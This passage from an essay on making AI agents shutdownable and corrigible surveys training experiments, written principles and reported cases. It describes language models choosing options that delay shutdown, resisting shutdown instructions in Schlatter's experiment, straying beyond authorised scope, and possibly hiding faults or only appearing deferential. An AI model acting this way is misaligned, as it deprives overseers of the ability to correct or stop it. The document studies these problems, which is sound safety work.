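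Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested Thornley's idea on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their training gave a model less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, so it learned to vary the length while still picking the best run of each. They then gave the models 500 new multiple-choice problems in which a model could make a late shutdown more likely. Doing so raised its expected score but lowered its score for every length. The average probability of choosing this option fell from 62 to 30 per cent for Qwen and from 42 to 23 per cent for Llama.

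Training also cut the share of problems on which influencing shutdown was a model's most likely choice, from 59 per cent to 1 per cent for Qwen and from 53 per cent to zero for Llama. This is early evidence that training can produce the preferences Thornley wants. But a 30 per cent chance of giving something up to delay shutdown is high for a safety measure, and the models were choosing between written options, with no real shutdown switch involved. When a delay raised the score for every length, Qwen favoured it, as the theory predicts.

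The main drawback is that the machine can't value extra time even when people want it to. In one of the researchers' small grid worlds, a machine can collect a coin worth 2 before shutdown, or press a button that delays shutdown and collect a coin worth 4. An ordinary machine presses the button and gets 4, while a perfectly neutral one presses it half the time and averages 3.

Thorstad compares this neutrality to a bad argument for tax evasion: you will be richer if you don't pay, whether or not you go to jail, so you shouldn't pay. The argument fails because paying makes jail less likely. Thornley discusses a similar puzzle and replies that such reasoning fails only for someone who prefers one of the outcomes, such as staying out of jail, and that his machine has no preference between a long run and a short one. His reply shows that the machine is consistent, but the user still loses a point.

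The fixed-goal objection applies to a machine of this kind, which will go on making paperclips until somebody stops it. The proposal only removes the machine's reason to give anything up to stay on, so people still have to notice the problem in time. Thornley presents it as a third line of defence, for use if designers fail to give machines either the right goals or a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown.

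Benavoli and colleagues also use incomplete preferences, but the preferences are the human's. Developers usually make raters choose one of two answers. A rater who can't compare the two may choose differently the next time, and the machine will treat the reversal as an error. A machine has less reason to defer to people who err, so Benavoli and colleagues want its model of human preferences to allow for answers that a person can't compare.

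### Teaching deference as a skill of its own

Paul Christiano has proposed aiming directly at corrigibility. A machine would learn to keep its overseers informed, help them find its faults and let them correct it, without first learning everything they value. He argues that it need not be perfect at this at first, because a machine that is roughly willing to accept correction will help people repair its remaining faults. This assumes that those faults don't affect the willingness itself. If a machine hides some of its faults, including the habit of hiding them, people won't repair the ones that matter most.

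Developers could teach deference by including many shutdown requests and corrections in training, which Thorstad thinks would improve safety. They could also train the people who give feedback to consider consequences carefully and avoid choices that close off later options. A machine that learns from these people may become cautious too.

Researchers disagree about whether the lesson would carry over to new situations. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár studied a machine that can shut itself down or move to other states, none of which it met in training. For any reward function that makes shutdown best, swapping the rewards for shutdown and for a state the machine can keep returning to gives another function that fits the training equally well. If the machine is patient enough, the new function makes it avoid shutdown. If there are nine such states and all the functions are equally likely,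 the machine would choose shutdown at most one time in ten.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these functions are equally likely, because trained systems learn general features of situations. A system that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake either. He is right that training usually carries over better than Krakovna and Kramár's model implies. But the system must also have learned the intended feature. If every shutdown request in training came during an obvious test, it might have learned to stop only during tests.

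Thornley is less optimistic about training an aversion to resisting shutdown. Developers may reward the wrong behaviour, the machine may learn the wrong lesson even from the right rewards, and nobody can yet check which lesson it has learned. The machine might also start working against its training partway through. He adds that what counts as resistance depends on what people want. Avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user is resistance, for example, while avoiding it by satisfying her is not. Learning deference therefore takes some understanding of human values, though less than learning all of them would. If raters see only part of what the machine does, as in Lang and colleagues' examples, training may reward it for looking deferential.

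The fixed-goal objection is weakest here, because people can decide later what they want the machine to do. If they change their minds about noise in the kitchen, a deferential robot changes its behaviour too. The rules for whose orders count and how the machine recognises them stay fixed, so it would also obey an impostor who passes as the owner. Even when the orders come from the real owner, a robot that follows all of them gives up the benefit of correcting her mistakes, which was 0.27 points per evening in Maya's case.

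### Written principles

AI developers also write down how their models should behave and train the models to follow the text. This can settle how a model should act when ratings leave the question open. For example, ratings don't show whether users want flattery or merely fall for it, but a rule that puts accuracy above flattery applies in either case.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models gives the highest priority to not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI. Claude may object to an instruction or refuse to take part, but it should not lie, sabotage work or resist shutdown and retraining. Anthropic wants this priority to hold regardless of Claude's other values and how much Claude trusts its own judgement. In Russell's proposal, by contrast, the machine defers because it is uncertain. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec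 ranks instructions by who gives them, with OpenAI's own rules above those of developers and users. It also rules out self-preservation and avoiding shutdown as goals in themselves.

Russell's definition of behaviour includes commands, so written principles count as human evidence too. But a machine in an assistance game would treat them the way Inverse Reward Design treats Alice's reward function, as something written with only certain situations in mind. It might conclude that the passage about shutdown was a mistake. Developers who want that passage to work as a safeguard can't let the machine draw this conclusion.

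Writing a rule down doesn't ensure that a model will follow it. Nayebi objects that training on written principles usually merges them into one learned score, so nothing guarantees that obedience will take priority when principles conflict. Benavoli and colleagues report that in Schlatter's shutdown experiment, most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though developers generally intend the system prompt to take precedence.

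Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. If the report is right, a developer with written rules about scope can still produce a model that breaks such limits, and tests can reveal the problem before release. The rules may still have helped, because a model trained without them might have strayed further. We also can't tell from the report whether a machine that was uncertain about its reward would have done better.

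Written principles are less fixed than the coffee robot's reward function. A model that understands language can apply "do not disturb the household" to a sleeping baby whom nobody mentioned, although it relies on what it has learned from human writing to do this. Developers can also amend the principles. But an amendment changes a model's behaviour only if the model accepts retraining, so if it fails to learn the passage about correction, developers might not be able to fix the rest.
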